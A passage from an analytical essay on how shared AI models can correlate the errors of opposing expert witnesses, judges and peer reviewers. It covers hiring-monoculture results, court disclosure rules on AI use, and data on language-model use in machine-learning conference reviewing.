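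There were only five wrong calls, the participants were beginners, and the system was not a language model. The result could reverse with a language model, which learns largely from what people, including experts, have written. Spiro compared the topics on which forecasters and models had been too confident that something would happen. Across five topics, human errors by topic from before ChatGPT correlated at 0.87 with the models' errors. Both overestimated the chance of events in technology by 25 percentage points. This similarity may be luck, because there were only five topics and 16 technology questions from that period. If it is real, the table's overlap columns are the ones that apply to language models, and sharing a model adds to experts' common errors even when they use it lightly.

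### Narrower ideas

Many studies report that people who use the same model produce a narrower range of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed toys. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas, though this task had the most extreme result of those tested. The review also cites a study of 52,000 chess players who played better with AI feedback but converged on similar openings.

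Writing with AI can also make people's work more alike. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made the group's work less varied. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which people writing with a model trained on human feedback produced less varied content than people writing alone.

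These tasks reward variety for its own sake, and most have no correct answer, so they provide little evidence about shared errors. When there is a correct answer, a narrower range of answers can be an improvement. *Effect of AI-driven simulation integrated with virtual case-based training* reports on junior eye doctors whose training included AI. After 12 weeks, their agreement with an expert consensus scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 for conventionally trained doctors. This convergence is presumably good for patients, unless the consensus was wrong.

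The creative studies are more relevant to one part of an expert's work, the choice of method. There are several respectable ways to value a broken oil contract. If both experts ask a model which ones to consider, and it omits the same one each time, neither report will discuss it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of people writing metaphors, found that variety fell mainly when AI supplied the ideas and survived when people kept generating the ideas themselves. An economist might therefore reduce the risk by listing the possible methods before asking a model about any of them.

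### What keeps experts' errors apart

Experts may not avoid shared errors by wording their questions differently. Kohli tried rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and making the models' answers more random, but the nine models were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

Wording matters much more when it adds an opinion. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated a stock market with 15 traders, five from each of three small open-weight model families. When a company announced layoffs and the text explained them, one family's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. After one announcement of a share issue, Mistral models trading only with each other placed only buy orders, while Qwen models trading only with each other placed only sell orders. These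 were small models facing news that an investor could reasonably read either way. Still, opposing experts who describe a dispute in their clients' terms will probably get different answers. As with the two slanted oil prices, both answers will still contain the model's own error.

Separate evidence is a better source of variety. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that models with different pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their answers more substantially than models that all had the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Opposing experts often have separate evidence, since each may have interviewed different people and seen documents that the other has not. This advantage shrinks once they exchange documents, and most of the evidence relevant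 to a ten-year oil price forecast was already public.

Experts also share fewer errors when they correct the model's output, especially if they draw on different experience. One economist might lower the model's price estimate after years of watching shale producers, and another might raise it after working on refinery contracts.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Sharing a model that makes experts more alike can fail to help the group, even if the model is more accurate than they are. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for a case in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or buy a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes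 the highest candidate still available on its list.

As an invented example, suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and third 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so one of them gets the outstanding candidate 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. When it fails, it has hired an ordinary candidate. The other firm then succeeds if its recruiter ranked the outstanding candidate first, or second behind the person already hired, which happens 60% + 10% = 70% of the time. One of the two firms therefore gets the outstanding candidate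 60% + 40% × 70% = 88% of the time. The recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm but do better together because one can correct the other's mistake.

However, neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. The table gives a firm's own chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over the two possible hiring orders.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
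|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each ends up with 42.5%, when both could have had 44%. This can happen without any unusual event, such as a sudden change in the job market that the algorithm's designers did not foresee.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If it ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, two firms sharing it would hire that candidate 90% of the time, more often than if they used the two recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove only that, under certain conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that both firms would choose even though it leaves them worse off overall.

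Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best arrangement would achieve. They call this reassuring, although losing half would be a disaster in most settings. The guarantee requires each source of advice to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If that condition fails badly enough, the loss has no limit. A model that has learned a mistaken consensus about future oil prices could fail this condition on the questions where a tribunal most needs a second opinion.

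Kim and colleagues simulated a related harm with real résumés. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead chosen its quarter at random and independently, the figure would be about 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuited to the job, so the gap may overstate the effect of shared error.

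Expert witnesses have incentives similar to those of the hiring firms. Each will probably produce a better report with a good model, whatever the other side does. In the hiring example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to use its recruiter, which gets the outstanding candidate hired 91% of the time. A tribunal might likewise learn most if one expert used the model and the other worked without it, but neither side has much reason to give up the model.

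## Opposing experts in court

If neither side will give up its model, the court has to rely on the trial to find the mistakes that models cause. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries expect trials to be good at this, because each side can hire an expert to look for faults in the other's report. Balisagar argues that shared models weaken this safeguard. The argument has four steps:

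1. Opposing experts expose each other's errors because their blind spots differ.
2. Experts who use the same or similar models come to have the same blind spots.
3. Cross-examination cannot expose an omission that neither side has noticed.
4. Trials therefore lose some of their power to find errors.

Balisagar argues that researchers in a library used to stop their research at different points because they had read different books and learned from different teachers, so their gaps tended to cancel out. If two experts both stop where an AI model's answer stops, their reports will have the same gap. Balisagar says that opposing reports and cross-examination by opposing counsel exist to expose an expert's bias towards the client, and that they don't address a bias towards the same AI model that both experts share.

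Balisagar adds that a wide gap between two careful experts suggests to a tribunal that the question is open. If a model drew both experts towards one answer, the question would look more settled than it is. This is right in principle, but paid experts also differ for reasons other than uncertainty. In the 2013 experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, part of the gap came from which side the experts believed they were working for.

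### The motive to find fault

Opposing experts find errors partly because they know different things and partly because their clients want them to. Using the same AI model affects only what they know. In a dispute over money, almost every error hurts one side, so someone nearly always has a motive to find it. In the oil dispute, for example, a price that is four dollars too high costs the respondent about 800 million dollars, so it has good reason to pay for another month of searching.

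Judges also compare the experts' reasons rather than counting how many experts agree. They can prefer one expert to another or reject a view that both hold, so two reports with the same error do not necessarily mislead a court.

These are good replies, but a motive to find mistakes helps only if someone knows where to look. Lawyers rely heavily on their own expert for that, and an expert who has missed the lower oil forecasts cannot point to them. Brandon Mayfield's defence expert had a strong motive to find the mistake in the FBI's fingerprint match, but agreed with it. Judges rarely search for faults in evidence that neither side disputes, and in England it can be unfair for them to reject it. In *Griffiths v TUI* (2023), the UK Supreme Court ruled for a holidaymaker because the trial judge had rejected his expert's report although the other side had chosen not to cross-examine the expert.

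A rough calculation shows how much a shared model could reduce the chance of catching an error. If each expert is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and the model is no better, then when the claimant's expert is wrong, the chance that the respondent's expert is wrong too is 0.2 + 0.8ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two experts' errors. The table uses the correlations calculated earlier for two experts who share a model whose errors overlap with their own.

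| Share of answers each expert takes from the model | Error correlation (ρ) | Chance that the opposing expert makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 36% |
| One in three | 0.29 | 43% |
| Half | 0.40 | 52% |
| All | 1.00 | 100% |

Opposing experts were never a complete safeguard, because even without a model the respondent's expert would make the same mistake more than a third of the time. If experts take a third of their answers from a model, this rises by only about seven percentage points. A strong motive to find fault should lower these figures, except for experts who copy every answer, because they aren't looking for faults.

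As with the majority votes earlier, a more accurate model can make up for this loss, but how easily depends on how often the judge picks the right expert when they disagree. Suppose two experts work without a model, are each right 80% of the time, and have an error correlation of 0.2. Both are wrong in 7.2% of cases, and they disagree in 25.6%. If the judge picks the right expert in nine out of ten disagreements, the court is wrong 9.8% of the time. If both experts instead copy a model that is right 90% of the time, the court is wrong about as often, in 10% of cases. If the judge picks the right expert in only three out of four disagreements, the court is wrong 13.6% of the time without the model, so it would do better if both experts copied it.

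The objection to opposing experts using the same model is weaker where the model has a good record, but no model has one for ten-year oil price forecasts. When both experts copy the model, any wrong judgment rests on undisputed evidence, so the losing side has little to use in an appeal.

### Courts that want experts to agree

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an English judge can order the two sides to share a *single joint expert*, which is common when the sum in dispute is modest. If each side has its own expert, the judge can order the experts to meet, narrow their differences, and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree.

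This counts against the claim that courts need experts with different blind spots. A single joint expert has one set of blind spots, and courts evidently think that is often good enough. Two experts who share a model are very unlikely to be less useful than one.

Balisagar accepts that tribunals are usually right to welcome agreement between experts, and that the wish for agreement is also why courts appoint single joint experts. But a tribunal cannot tell whether two experts agree because they reached the same view separately or because they used the same model. When a court appoints a single joint expert, the court and the parties know they have one opinion, and the parties can put written questions to the expert and sometimes ask to call another. If two experts share a model without anyone knowing, the court gives their agreement the weight of two opinions, and the parties pay for both.

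The experts' meeting can make this worse. Suppose the two oil experts both arrive with a price of 74 dollars. They record it as agreed, so it is no longer in dispute when the barristers prepare their questions, and the trial moves on to the discount rate. Without a model, one expert might have arrived with 78 and the other with 66. They would then have had to explain the difference to each other, and one might have mentioned a forecast the other had never seen.

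But the meeting is also the best opportunity to discover that both experts used the same model. They normally meet without lawyers, and each knows enough to ask how the other arrived at a figure. If both say they started by asking a chatbot for the main forecasts, they can look for other forecasts before they record anything as agreed.

### Nobody has measured convergence

Models make similar errors, and people adopt some of them. As further evidence, Balisagar cites a 2025 study in which the answers of 21 language models varied far less than those of a representative sample of 15,000 people in five countries. The questions were about everyday preferences, however, and Balisagar says that applying the result to damages work is only an analogy.

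Unlike ordinary users, opposing experts also receive different instructions and assumptions from their lawyers. A prompt that favours the client can push the two reports further apart, although both may still contain the model's error. Firms may also give a model material that the other side lacks. Balisagar expects this to favour firms with decades of their own case files, although an able newcomer might still beat a complacent firm. If one side lacks such files, only the other side's expert may be able to get something other than the model's usual answer.

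A colleague suggested to Balisagar that the worry might be unfounded because experts will go on disagreeing widely. Balisagar replies that we can see how much experts still disagree, but not how much more they might have disagreed had they written their reports without a model. This is a fair reply, but the same lack of evidence prevents Balisagar from showing that experts now disagree less, and the essay concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated the problem in expert evidence.

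Researchers could start with published judgments, which often record both experts' figures, and compare the gaps in, say, share valuation disputes from before and after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But parties tend to settle when their experts' figures are close. If models brought those figures closer together, more cases would settle before judgment, and the gaps in the remaining cases might not shrink.

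An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give the same file to a hundred valuers, tell half of them they were working for the claimant and half for the respondent, and let half of each group use a model. They could measure the gap between the two sides' figures and count the relevant sources that nobody on either side mentioned. The count would test Balisagar's claim better than the gap, because a model can lead two experts to miss the same forecast even if working for opposing clients keeps their figures far apart.

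### What a cross-examiner can find

A barrister can get information from the client as well as from the expert. The respondent in the oil dispute is probably an energy company, whose traders and planners have followed the market for years and may know which forecasts the reports omit. This is the strongest reply to the claim that cross-examination cannot expose a shared omission, at least in commercial disputes. It is much weaker when the client is an injured patient or a parent in a family court, who has no staff to ask.

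A barrister could also paste the other side's report into another company's model, ask for the most serious omissions, and have a list within minutes. This would work best for well-known criticisms, which Balisagar got from a model just by asking. The model was less helpful on forecasters who had beaten the consensus, and another company's model may have the same weakness.

Prompt records from both experts can also help counsel see whether the experts asked the same question and received the same list of forecasts. The records cannot show which forecasts the list left out, but counsel who know that the list came from a model have a reason to look for them. The 3M case shows how much such records can reveal about one expert's slant. They would probably be less striking evidence of a gap that both experts share, because their questions might both be sensible.

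All these checks are weaker if the lawyers use similar models. For example, the respondent's barrister might prepare for cross-examination by asking a model what is wrong with the claimant's report. If the model gives the same account of the market that both experts started from, the barrister will ask good questions on other points but won't ask about the missing forecasts.

The court may never learn that this has happened. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council, in its final report published in October 2026, decided against generally requiring lawyers to declare AI use in documents such as statements of case and written arguments. The council reasoned that lawyers are already responsible for the accuracy of these documents. That responsibility covers invented cases, but a document can be accurate in every sentence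 and still omit what both experts omitted.

Law Gazette reported that judges in England and Wales also have a Microsoft language model on their computers. The experts in *Cornwall* and *Weber* both used Microsoft's Copilot, so an expert and a judge could easily be using related products.

Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, the judiciary will adopt AI to support judges' decisions but not to replace them. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that judges may not use AI to determine the outcome of a case or let it replace their own reasoning and assessment of evidence. They may use only approved tools, with web access switched off. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every AI output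 used in judicial work.

These rules should stop a judge from asking a chatbot for the price of oil. They protect less well against omissions in a summary. The judiciary has run pilots on summarising material, building chronologies and analysing documents, and a judge could reasonably see summarising two long expert reports as a lower-risk use. Suppose one expert mentions the lower forecasts in a footnote on page 90, and the summary omits them. The judge could check every sentence of the summary against the reports and still not learn about the footnote. To check for omissions, the judge would have to read the reports, which most judges presumably still do in a dispute worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

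Switching off web access should limit the judge's model to the documents that the parties have tested, which is fair to both sides. But the model then cannot look up a forecast that both experts missed.

### What disclosure rules would show

Several courts and other bodies have proposed or adopted rules requiring experts to disclose their use of AI. Balisagar supports these rules but thinks they are aimed at careless use, such as failing to check a wrong answer. Two careful experts could each disclose their use fully and honestly, and their reports could still cover a narrower range of opinion than the published literature.

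In England, the rules do not yet include a specific declaration. The Civil Justice Council's interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, warned that language models inevitably reflect errors and biases in their training data, which lawyers may find harder to identify than invented cases. Balisagar's worry is similar, but the report did not discuss two sides absorbing the same errors. Mondaq's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI* reported that the council proposed at that stage that experts should explain how they had used AI.

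The council's final report recommended a declaration only where AI had generated or influenced the substantive content of an expert's report. The expert would have to give enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith expected the declaration to cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. She expected experts to name the tool only "exceptionally". The council also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026).

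If both oil experts made this declaration, the tribunal would know that a model had influenced both reports, though it might not know that it was the same model. The tribunal could still give less weight to the experts' agreement, because two leading models from different companies also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Balisagar is right that a declaration would not bring back the missing forecasts, but the tribunal would know not to treat two matching prices as two separate estimates.

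The larger uncertainty is whether the respondent's expert, who used the model only to find forecasts and then read them, would have to declare anything. Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group, had earlier suggested that an expert need not declare AI that merely sifted a large volume of material, unless the search method became relevant, for instance because the expert told the court that these were the only important documents. Experts rarely claim this outright in a damages report, but a reader may still assume that a list of forecasts is reasonably complete. The final recommendation may well cover such searches, because they influence the content of a report, but it would help if the new rule covered them explicitly.

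The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note* (2026), which is in force, requires experts to disclose their use of generative AI if it summarised or analysed information that they rely on for an opinion. They must also disclose any other use that might reasonably affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court deals with it. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and briefly states where and how the expert used AI. Experts must also be ready to tell the court which tool they used and why.

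A judge there can therefore find out whether both experts used the same model, but has to think to ask. The court intends to use disclosures under the practice note to gather information about AI in its proceedings. It could count how often both experts in a case relied on a model and how often those experts agreed.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter and requires experts to get its permission before using generative AI to prepare a report. Experts therefore have to disclose their plans before the model can influence the report, and the other side can object. But an expert who only asks a model where to look, and then writes the whole report themselves, might reasonably think they don't need permission.

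Unlike a disclosure rule, a rule requiring the court's permission to use a model would let a judge limit use to one expert. As in the hiring example, the court might learn most that way. Few judges would want to do this, since the side without the model would complain of unequal treatment and the court would be choosing an expert's working methods. A judge could more fairly let both experts use a model on the condition that each first records an estimate made without one.

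Arbitration, in which the parties choose a private tribunal instead of a court, has less strict rules. Balisagar describes two sets of guidelines. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's guidelines of April 2024 leave disclosure to be judged case by case. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline of March 2025 links it to whether AI use might affect the evidence, the outcome, or the delegation of an expert's duties. An expert who honestly believes that a model only helped with a search could decide under either that there was nothing to disclose. Balisagar would like the main arbitration institutions to publish regularly revised guidance that covers a narrower range of opinion. The International Chamber of Commerce's task force on AI might be able to provide this.

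In the United States, the proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would not have applied to either oil expert. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), it would apply when a party offers AI output that amounts to an expert opinion. The rule was proposed because parties might submit such output with no expert to defend it, and it would have held the output to Rule 702's reliability standards for human experts. An expert who adopts a model's price and testifies to it already has to satisfy Rule 702.

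The agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on proposed Rule 707. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, so it could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The delay makes little difference to shared errors, because the rule would not have required experts to disclose anything about their own use of models.

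American courts that order experts to hand over their prompts probably do more than any of these rules to expose a shared source. The table compares them, assuming both oil experts comply fully.

| Rule | What the expert has to disclose | Would it show that both used the same model? | Would it show what both reports omit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (recommended) | That AI generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail to test the evidence | Only if the expert also names the tool | No |
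| Federal Court of Australia | Where and how the expert used generative AI on the material behind the opinion | If the court asks | No |
| New South Wales | The planned use, when asking for permission | Probably | No |
| Arbitration guidelines | Depends on the case | Sometimes | No |
| US Rule 707 (stalled) | Nothing about the expert's own use | No | No |
| US orders to hand over prompts | The prompts, and usually the answers | Yes | Partly, because readers can see which questions nobody asked |

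### Better ways to find a shared gap

In England, Practice Direction 35 already requires experts to summarise the range of opinion on a question, where there is one, and to give reasons for their own view within it. If opposing experts both get the range from a model, they can both follow this rule in good faith and still leave out the same 60-dollar forecasts. Judges could strengthen the rule with little effort by asking experts how they established the range. If an expert relied on one conversation with a chatbot, the court would then know that the expert's account of the range is probably weak.

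Another remedy is for experts to keep a dated record of their provisional views. Balisagar recommends that experts form a view before consulting a model. If they also write it down and keep it, the court gets a rough version of the reports they would have written without the model. Suppose the claimant's expert first wrote 78 dollars and the respondent's expert 66, and after using a model they reported 75 and 73. The gap has fallen from twelve dollars to two, and the tribunal can ask each expert what evidence narrowed it. They may have a good answer, such as a forecast that both had overlooked.

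Lawyers will dislike having experts record a provisional figure before consulting a model, because the other side could use it to attack the final one. For example, the respondent's barrister could ask why an estimate rose by ten dollars after the claimant's solicitors read a draft. Experts might respond by writing vague notes, or by consulting the model first and then inventing a provisional view. A court could reduce the problem by asking only for the disputed figure and a few lines of reasons. Each expert could lodge these with the court under seal, for the judge to open only if the final reports agree. The court would probably still struggle to prove that an expert had not asked a model beforehand.

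An expert's use of an AI model is easier to check if the prompts are preserved. The expert should keep both the questions and the answers, unlike in *R v FGD*, where only the AI's side of the conversation survived. The record should also give the model's version and the date, because companies replace their models and a repeated question may get a different answer. With this record, the other side's expert can ask the model questions that the first expert did not.

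Preserving prompts has another drawback besides the hundreds of pages that someone has to read. A careful expert will ask a model for the best arguments against the client's case, and a barrister could quote the answer as though the expert believed it. If this happens often, experts will stop asking, and their reports will get worse. To prevent this, judges would need to treat such questions as a sign of care and be sceptical of a record that contains only questions favourable to the client.

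The cheapest remedy is to ask both experts the same questions about their tools and require the answers in their joint statement:

- Did you use a language model, and if so, which one and for what?
- Which of the sources in your report did you first learn about from it?
- How did you look for serious opinions that it had not mentioned?

A lawyer can already ask most of these questions, but only of the other side's expert, and the useful information comes from comparing both experts' answers. If both experts found nine of their ten forecasts through a model, the judge can ask them to search again by another route, such as a specialist library or a colleague who disagrees with the consensus. This would take perhaps a few days, which is worthwhile when a difference of two dollars a barrel is worth 400 million dollars.

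Experts may not remember where they first heard of a source, and many will have used models on earlier cases. An economist who has read model-written summaries of the oil market for three years could write a provisional view without using a chatbot and still repeat much of what one would have written. For important disputes, a court might therefore want to involve at least one person who learned the subject without relying on AI models.

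## Peer review

A journal editor can choose reviewers for what they know, whereas the parties to a lawsuit pick experts who will help them win. In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research* (2026), Cornel Nesseler, a professor at the University of Stavanger, describes guest-editing a paper with solid statistics but disorganized theory. Nesseler sent it to two specialists in the theory, and both recommended rejection. But their reports were mostly about statistical methods, one of them almost entirely, and both ended by asking for more on ethics, which the paper already covered in a full paragraph. Nesseler suspected that AI had written large parts of both reports. The chief editor said to treat them as genuine unless the reviewers had ticked a box declaring AI use, and Nesseler stepped down.

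Nesseler's suspicion may have been wrong. Theorists can have good reasons to comment on statistics, and the two reports made contrasting statistical suggestions, which is some evidence that they came from different sources. If the suspicion was right, the journal got two votes against the paper and very little of the expertise Nesseler had wanted.

### What a second reviewer adds

An editor can reject a paper over a flaw that only one reviewer noticed, so a flaw gets through only if every reviewer misses it. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching a serious flaw, and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers will catch it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²) and three will catch it 78% of the time. Reviewers with different specialisms may do better, since a statistician and a theorist will tend to miss different things.

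Now suppose a language model catches the flaw 60% of the time, more often than any single reviewer does. If both reviewers just pass on what the model finds, together they catch 60% of flaws, fewer than they would have caught without it. If they instead work without the model and the editor gets its report as a third review, the three catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.6² = 86%. The figures are invented, but the results would rank the same way for any model that is better than one reviewer and worse than two.

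Disagreement between independent reviewers is also useful to an editor. If one reviewer calls a paper's central assumption absurd and another finds it natural, the editor knows the field has not settled the matter and can ask a third. Two reviewers who took their view from the same model would probably agree, and the editor would have no reason to ask anyone else.

### How this differs from a trial

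Judges mostly weigh experts' reasons, and so do journal editors. In computer science, where conference papers count for as much as journal articles, many conferences also ask reviewers for numerical scores. Senior researchers called area chairs use the scores and written reviews to recommend decisions on thousands of papers. The arithmetic of averaging correlated opinions therefore applies better to conference reviewing than to expert testimony in court.

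Reviewers also have much less reason to look for faults than the respondent in the oil dispute, who has so much to lose from an inflated price that somebody will pay to find the mistake. Reviewers are usually unpaid and rarely face consequences for what they overlook. Authors have a strong motive to rebut unfair criticism, and many conferences let them reply before the decision, but they have no motive to point out what a favourable review missed. Mistakes in an author's favour therefore get less scrutiny than mistakes against them.

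Authors may also have used the same model as their reviewers. Before its 2026 deadline, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered authors feedback from a Google tool, which commented on about 4,500 papers. Suppose such a tool finds 60 of every 100 flaws in draft papers and the authors correct them. If two reviewers then work without the tool and catch 64% of the other 40, about 14 flaws remain, the same number as when the editor received the model's report as a third review. If the reviewers rely on the same tool, it will probably find little new, and most of the 40 will be published.

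People who worry about shared models in peer review can argue that journals and conferences will accept more papers with flaws that models miss, and reject more good papers that models undervalue. On this argument, reviewers catch more together because they know and miss different things. Many of them now use models, and reviews that come from models contain similar observations and omissions. Editors usually cannot tell which reviews came from a model, so they count two such reviews as two opinions.

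### Two committees and the same papers

The argument assumes that human reviewers differ, and they do. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same sample of papers separately. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that the committees disagreed on about 25% of them. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

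The two figures describe nearly the same result, though the second sounds much worse. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25. Each has then accepted 12 or 13 papers that the other rejected, which is about half of its list. Committees that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, so real committees disagree only about a third less than they would by chance.

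Some of this disagreement is noise. A reviewer may be tired, skip an appendix, or mark more strictly than most, and might give a different score a month later. The rest is information about the paper, because researchers with different training notice different strengths and can reasonably value them differently. Baumann and colleagues cite a later analysis that found accepted papers' scores did not predict how often other researchers cited them. They take this as a sign that the papers' future importance was partly uncertain, but it could also mean that the scores were mostly noise.

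An editor can often tell from the reviewers' reasons whether a disagreement is noise or a difference in judgment. If one reviewer complains about a missing comparison and the other points to the page where it appears, the disagreement was noise, and the page reference settles it. If they agree on what the paper did but disagree about whether it was worth doing, rereading the paper will not settle it.

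Averaging several reviewers reduces noise, and a good model might reduce it too. But if two committees followed the same model, they would agree on nearly every paper, so the NeurIPS experiment would make their reviewing look almost perfect even if their decisions had not improved.

### How many reviews involve a model

The earliest large count comes from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the conference's 28,028 reviews through a program that detects machine-written text. They measured the program's false-alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT existed and subtracted it from the 2024 result. At least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews involved AI, and nearly half of the papers received at least one such review.

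Two years later, Baumann and colleagues used a newer detector's labels for 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that 21% were classed as fully AI-generated. The latest figures come from ICML 2026, where some reviewers had agreed not to use a language model and others could use one for limited purposes. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (a different Kim from the study of models' wrong answers), surveyed the reviewers anonymously afterwards. Half reported using a model, including 22.5% of those who had agreed not to. In a sample of reviews, a detector classed 52% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37% for papers under the looser policy.

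These detectors can misclassify a human opinion with polished wording as a machine's, so the survey is a better guide to how reviewers used models. The most common uses were polishing the reviewer's own text (74% of those who used a model) and understanding the paper (67%). Among reviewers under the looser policy, 41% said a model had helped them check technical correctness, and 15% said they had used one to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the policy forbade. Reviewers therefore use models in a large share of reviews, but models form the opinion in a much smaller share.

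AI use was also associated with higher scores in 2024. Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper and found that the AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. They then paired papers that had similar topics and identical scores from their other reviews, but only one paper in each pair had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if it was near the borderline. Reviewers who used AI in 2024 may have been more lenient to begin with, so the model may not have caused all of these differences.

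### Whether reviews become more alike

The argument depends most heavily on the claim that model-written reviews resemble each other. Baumann and colleagues scored the similarity of reviews from ICLR 2026 with a program that compares meaning and wording and gives a maximum score of 1. Reviews that appeared fully AI-generated averaged 0.486 when compared with one another across different papers, while all the other reviews averaged 0.467. The difference is real but small, and it grew only slightly when the researchers compared just the parts that list weaknesses and questions.

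They found much larger differences when they generated AI reviews of 60 papers themselves. Human reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. The AI reviews also repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Reviewers who take their questions from a model could easily send different authors the same request, much as Nesseler's two reviewers both asked for more on ethics.

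AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, so the second figure does not prove the models wrong. The models also gave higher scores, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people.

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI scores better predicted which papers ICLR accepted. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71% of the time. The comparison favours the human scores because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise. The people who made the decisions had also read the human reviews. The gap could mean that AI reviews are worse, but it would look much the same if area chairs simply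 trusted them less.

*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a study presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, used data from a major computer science conference to simulate panels with different proportions of human and AI reviewers. It reports that AI reviews were more positive and more alike, and that as their share grew, papers on applications did better at the expense of foundational and critical work. An author or editor who saw only one paper's reviews would not notice this shift. But models wrote the simulated AI reviews alone, whereas most real reviewers do at least some of the judging themselves.

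The only large randomised trial of a policy on model use found almost no effect on decisions. ICML took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved 10% of them, at random, to reviewers who had agreed to use no models. Kim and colleagues report that 27.0% of the moved papers were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the others, and that average scores on a six-point scale were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer. Scores were again nearly identical in a second comparison, of 940 papers that each had reviews from both randomised groups of reviewers.

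This is reassuring about the average paper, but the trial compared policies, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of using models. Many reviewers under the ban used a model anyway, which made the two groups more alike than their rules were. The trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.14 points from 2024. It also did not measure whether reviews of the same paper became more alike, and shared errors can increase while the average score stays the same.

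One of its figures bears on this indirectly. When reviewers' scores are more correlated, their errors cancel out less, so papers' average scores should vary more. With four reviewers per paper, about the number at ICML, a rise in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the standard deviation of average scores by about 8%, if nothing else changed. The standard deviation was slightly lower under the looser policy, at 0.72 against 0.74, which gives no sign that model use made scores more alike. This evidence is weak, because a model that made everyone's scores more cautious would reduce the variation and could hide the effect, and because two reviewers can give the same score while making quite different criticisms.

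### Reviews that authors can predict

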